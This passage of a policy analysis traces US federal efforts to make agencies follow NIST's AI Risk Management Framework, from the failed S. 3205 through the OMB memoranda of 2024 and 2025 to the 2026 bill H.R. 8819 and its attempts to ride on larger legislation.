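Committees also approved the other three bills, but none became law. The committees took months to send them to the full chambers, and all three arrived between December 16 and 18, 2024. That left less than three weeks, including the holidays, before the Congress ended on January 3. A bill at that stage usually needs to be uncontroversial enough to pass without a long debate, and every Republican on the committee had opposed S. 4495. Congress Docket (2024), a bill-tracking site, shows no further action on that bill.

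Moran and Warner could still have tried to attach S. 3205 to the defense authorization act or the year-end spending package. The bill's own record would not show such an attempt, so they may have made one, but if so, it failed.

Most bills in the 118th Congress failed. Members introduced more than 15,000, and fewer than 300 became law. The true success rate is somewhat higher because some of those laws contained the text of several bills, but most bills never get a committee vote. S. 3205 did worse than its closest competitors and about as well as a typical bill.

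In February 2024, R Street had been more hopeful. It took the bill's sponsors from both parties and in both chambers as a sign of "broad consensus around its merits" and of the political will to pass it. But only six members had sponsored the two versions when they were introduced, which showed that a few Republicans and Democrats liked the idea, not that any committee chair would make time for it. Axios had also thought that a House companion would give the bill momentum, but its other observation, that the bill was competing in "a crowded field of proposals", held up better.

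Congress may also have felt little urgency because the executive branch was already acting. CBO estimated that Comer's bill would cost only $6 million through 2029, partly because it expected existing executive orders and memoranda to satisfy most of the requirements.

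## Presidential directives and the second attempt in 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, three days before Moran introduced S. 3205. The order gave OMB 150 days to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, drawing on the NIST framework where appropriate. Agencies would therefore get binding rules for their riskiest AI even if Congress did not act.

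### The 2024 memoranda

OMB issued those rules in March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10. Agencies had to appoint chief AI officers, and from December 1, 2024, they had to stop using any AI that affected rights or safety unless it met the minimum practices. But OMB could grant an extension of up to a year, and a chief AI officer could waive a practice for a particular system.

The fraud-scoring tool would almost certainly have been covered. The agency would have had to assess the tool's impact, test it under realistic conditions, have someone outside the development team evaluate it, and keep monitoring it. It would also have had to check for discrimination, consult the people affected, tell claimants when the tool counted against them, and offer human review. These steps resemble the framework's map, measure and manage functions, but an agency that skipped them had to switch the tool off, and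 S. 3205 had no comparable penalty.

In M-24-10, OMB wrote its own list of practices instead of making the framework mandatory, and encouraged agencies to use the framework for risks the list did not cover.

A second memorandum, M-24-18, required agencies buying AI that affected rights or safety to get contract terms, such as access to information about the vendor's product testing, that would let them carry out the minimum practices. It did not require every supplier to attest to NIST's standards, as S. 3205 would have.

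The memoranda were also much narrower than the bill. In their 2024 inventories, agencies listed just over 2,100 uses of AI and marked about 350 of them as affecting rights or safety. S. 3205 would also have covered the rest, except for national security systems. How much was lost when the bill failed therefore depends largely on how risky email sorting and similar uses are, and on whether agencies classified their systems honestly.

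### What changed in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. This ended the order's own instructions but not OMB's two memoranda, which were also based on earlier AI statutes. Three days later Trump ordered OMB to revise the memoranda, and they stayed in force until OMB replaced them on April 3. M-24-18 had barely taken effect by then, because it applied only to solicitations issued from late March.

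The replacements kept many of the earlier requirements despite the change of president. M-25-21 merged the two categories of risky AI into one, "high-impact" AI, which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must still test these systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who run them, provide human oversight and offer appeals. They had a year to comply, until April 2026, and chief AI officers can still grant waivers. OMB dropped the separate duties to reduce algorithmic discrimination and to let people opt out, although the impact assessment must still consider civil rights.

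M-25-22, which covers purchases, likewise requires contract terms that support the practices for high-impact AI. It emphasizes competition and buying American AI more than M-24-18 did, and it bars vendors from training publicly available AI on the government's nonpublic data without consent.

| | 2024 memoranda | 2025 memoranda | S. 3205 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Uses affecting rights or safety | High-impact uses | All AI outside national security systems |
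| Use of the framework | Encouraged | Not required | Required |
| If an agency does not comply | It must stop using the system, unless it has a waiver or extension | It must stop using the system, unless it has a waiver | No penalty |
| Supplier attestation | None | None | Required before any purchase |
| Who can repeal it | OMB | OMB | Congress |

The episode both supports and weakens the sponsors' argument that agencies needed a statute. OMB rewrote the rules within three months of a change of president, and protections against discrimination were weaker afterward. But the new administration, which had revoked Biden's order on its first day, kept most of the testing and monitoring. Even under S. 3205, it could have removed the same protections by having NIST revise the framework.

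The administration asked for such a revision in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and the new version is still in progress. Meanwhile, NIST has continued to build on the existing framework. In April 2026 it announced that it was developing a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*.

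### Agency practice

Agencies' use of AI grew quickly under these rules. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, reviewed 11 agencies in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Their reported uses of AI nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and their uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Officials said they had difficulty complying with existing federal policies and getting enough technical resources and money.

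These figures are weak evidence of how well agencies manage the risks. An inventory can show that an agency has a fraud-scoring tool and considers it high-impact, but not whether anyone tested the tool properly or acted on the results. The officials' complaint suggests that another layer of requirements would have burdened agencies, particularly since S. 3205 came without funding.

### The 2026 bill

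Lieu tried again on May 14, 2026, with H.R. 8819, the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026. Nunn and Beyer cosponsored it, as they had the 2024 House bill. That bill's other two cosponsors, Molinaro and Spanberger, had left the House. In a statement quoted by FedScoop, Beyer called the bill "a natural starting point" for making sure agencies have the tools to deal with AI's complexities.

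The House draft of March 3, 2026 has almost the same title as the earlier bills and almost the same stated purpose, "to require Federal agencies to use" the framework, but its substance is very different. Nearly every duty falls on NIST, and no clause directly orders agencies to use the framework.

NIST would write three sets of federal standards and guidelines. The first would set requirements, including minimum ones, for AI systems that agencies use or that contractors run for them. The second would cover managing the risks of AI across an agency's work, and the third would cover labeling synthetic content that agencies produce, such as AI-generated images. The standards and guidelines would have to be consistent with the framework only "as appropriate" or "to the extent practicable". NIST's director would then decide which standards were ready for widespread use and send them to the Secretary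 of Commerce, who could make them binding.

The 2026 bill omits much of S. 3205. It would not require suppliers to attest to anything before a sale, and it includes no initiative to recruit AI experts. OMB would only be consulted, and the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council would have no role.

Most of the deadlines are gone too. NIST would have 90 days to report to Congress after reviewing existing standards for testing AI purchases, but the review depends on funding. The work on new testing standards comes after the review, so a lack of money could delay both.

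The narrower design had one procedural advantage. The 2024 bill went to two House committees, but the House record shows that H.R. 8819 went only to Science, Space, and Technology. Lieu no longer needed the Oversight Committee, whose chair, James Comer, had preferred his own bill in 2024. None of the sponsors has said that this was the aim, and the narrower design gave up the direct orders to OMB and the procurement council.

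The draft also fixes some of the defects in S. 3205. It excludes national security systems from each set of standards, whereas S. 3205 excluded them from only part of its text. NIST would have to develop performance measures and periodically assess whether its standards work, which improves on the single early study in S. 3205. However, NIST would not have to send those assessments to Congress.

Lieu drafted a text very similar to the 2026 draft in June 2024, while his first bill was still pending, and used it again in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a proposed addition to that year's defense authorization act. The 2025 version was somewhat firmer. It required profiles for small businesses and minimum requirements for agency profiles, and it gave NIST 90 days after its review to start work on testing standards. The 2026 draft drops the small-business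 profiles, provides only for guidelines on agency profiles, and removes that deadline.

### What section 11331 makes binding

The legal force of the 2026 bill depends on section 11331 of title 40 of the US Code, which the government already uses for computer security. Under that section, NIST develops standards for federal information systems and the Secretary of Commerce issues them. Standards that set minimum requirements for information security are "compulsory and binding" on agencies. Other standards are binding to the extent the secretary decides is necessary to improve the efficiency or security of federal systems. Guidelines issued under the section are not compulsory.

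Suppose NIST wrote a standard for AI that screens benefit claims. It might require agencies to measure how many honest claimants a tool flags, and to stop automatic holds once that share passed 2%. The fraud-scoring tool, which flags 5%, would fail. But the agency could go on using it as before unless three officials acted:

1. NIST's director would have to judge the standard ready for widespread adoption. The bill sets no date for this.
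2. The Secretary of Commerce would have to issue the standard and make it compulsory. Section 11331 gives the secretary six months to decide whether to issue it.
3. The president would have to leave it alone, because the section lets the president disapprove or modify a standard in the public interest.

The second step could be awkward for fairness standards. A limit on wrongly held payments protects claimants, but the secretary would have to find that it made federal systems more efficient or more secure. The secretary might argue that wrongful holds are inefficient because they lead to appeals, but that is a strained reason for a rule meant mainly to keep people from missing their rent.

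A smaller legal problem is that section 11331 refers to standards that NIST develops under an older law on information systems, and the draft does not amend that section to mention AI standards. The instruction to submit AI standards "for promulgation under section 11331" is probably enough, but adding a sentence to the draft would have removed the doubt.

If a standard became binding, it would be much firmer than the framework, because an inspector could check the 2% limit. It would also affect suppliers, since an agency would have little reason to buy a product that could not meet it. Attestation could also return this way, because the bill asks for standards that "enable conformity assessment", meaning ways to check that a product complies, and a supplier's own declaration is one common form of that.

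H.R. 8819 is therefore potentially stricter than S. 3205 but guarantees less, because it could become law without ever binding an agency. S. 3205 would have required every agency head to conform to the framework, even if some conformed only loosely in practice.

### The task force's objection

Lieu and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led the House's Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, which published its report in December 2024. According to FedScoop, the task force said the framework "only sets the theoretical baseline" and "is not a standards document". Schoemaker had made much the same point earlier that year.

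H.R. 8819 answers this objection fairly well on paper. NIST would use the framework as a starting point to write standards with minimum requirements that someone could check. The answer is incomplete because the bill leaves all of the standards' content to NIST, including the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable. NIST declined to answer that question in the framework and might well decline again, by writing standards about which tests to run and leaving agencies to decide what results are good enough.

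The June 2024 text already had NIST writing standards for the Commerce Secretary to issue, six months before the report came out, so the report was apparently not why Lieu rewrote the bill. The idea could still have come from the task force's discussions, which began in February 2024, or the same people may have put it into both documents. No sponsor has publicly explained the change.

The bill also goes further than the task force, whose report recommended that Congress support NIST in developing "additional voluntary guidance" for agencies and suggested a profile of the framework for specific federal systems. A member could agree with those recommendations and still oppose binding standards.

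### The defense amendment

In June 2026 Lieu, Nunn and Beyer also offered their proposal as an amendment to the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027. Like the bill, the amendment would send NIST's standards to the Commerce Secretary. The summary submitted with it said more bluntly that agencies "and vendors" would be required to follow NIST's guidelines.

The amendment never reached a vote. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer to a bill of this kind, and members had submitted more than 1,000. House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026) lists the proposal as number 970 and marks it "Submitted" rather than "Made in Order", the label for amendments the committee allowed. The House rejected the committee's first terms for debate, 198–224, on June 30. It adopted a second set, 214–211, on July 21 and passed the defense bill that week, as House Republican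 Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced.

The list does not include reasons. Having sponsors from both parties was clearly not enough, since the committee also turned down many other bipartisan amendments. It allowed an amendment from Nunn, Lieu and others on a defense technology partnership with Taiwan, so it did not object to these particular sponsors. The likeliest explanation is that the AI amendment was about civilian agencies, while the Taiwan amendment and most others the committee allowed were about the Defense Department. However, the committee also turned down a proposal by Nunn and another Republican for a Defense Department report on hostile uses of AI.

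### Larger packages and the fight over state laws

Lieu gained another possible vehicle on April 27, 2026, when he and Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals. Agency risk management is a small part of it. The summary in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026) mentions updating how agencies govern AI and promoting "consistent adoption of risk-management frameworks". Nextgov/FCW's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package* adds that the bill has a provision on accountability when AI that agencies buy or use leads to flawed or biased decisions about individuals.

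"Promotes" is weaker than "requires", which may be why Lieu introduced H.R. 8819 separately less than three weeks later. The *American Leadership in AI Act* also had a harder path through the House because it was referred to several committees, including Education and Workforce, Judiciary, and Ways and Means, any of which could slow it down.

Meanwhile, the main argument in Congress about AI was whether federal law should override state laws. The Senate blocked one attempt in July 2025, and negotiators left another out of that year's final defense bill, MeriTalk reported. Lieu said at a summit that he was open to overriding state laws but that they "can't simply be replaced with nothing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025).

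The dispute continued in June 2026, when Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years but leave in place state laws on how people use AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), AI safety groups attacked the idea at once. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake", and his group had already started an advertising campaign in Massachusetts.

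The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office lists rules for developers of the most powerful models, workforce programs and research grants, but no requirement that agencies use the framework. The draft offers the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year for three years, while H.R. 8819 authorizes no money. In July Obernolte followed with another bill on the most advanced models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

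H.R. 8819 does not affect state laws, so it could have passed on its own without resolving that dispute. But a small bill from a member of the minority party usually has to be attached to a larger one to pass, and the largest AI packages were either stalled by the dispute or dealt with other subjects. In *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, July 2026), Lieu complained that he could not name one law with AI guardrails that House Republican leaders had passed that term.

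The House Science Committee, at least, was willing to approve AI bills. The committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* records favorable votes on bills about federal data and AI security. Judging by their numbers, both were introduced after Lieu's. As of early December 2026, there was no known committee vote on H.R. 8819, and Moran and Warner were not known to have reintroduced their bill in the Senate. H.R. 8819 would need a sponsor or a willing committee there before the Congress ends in January 2027.
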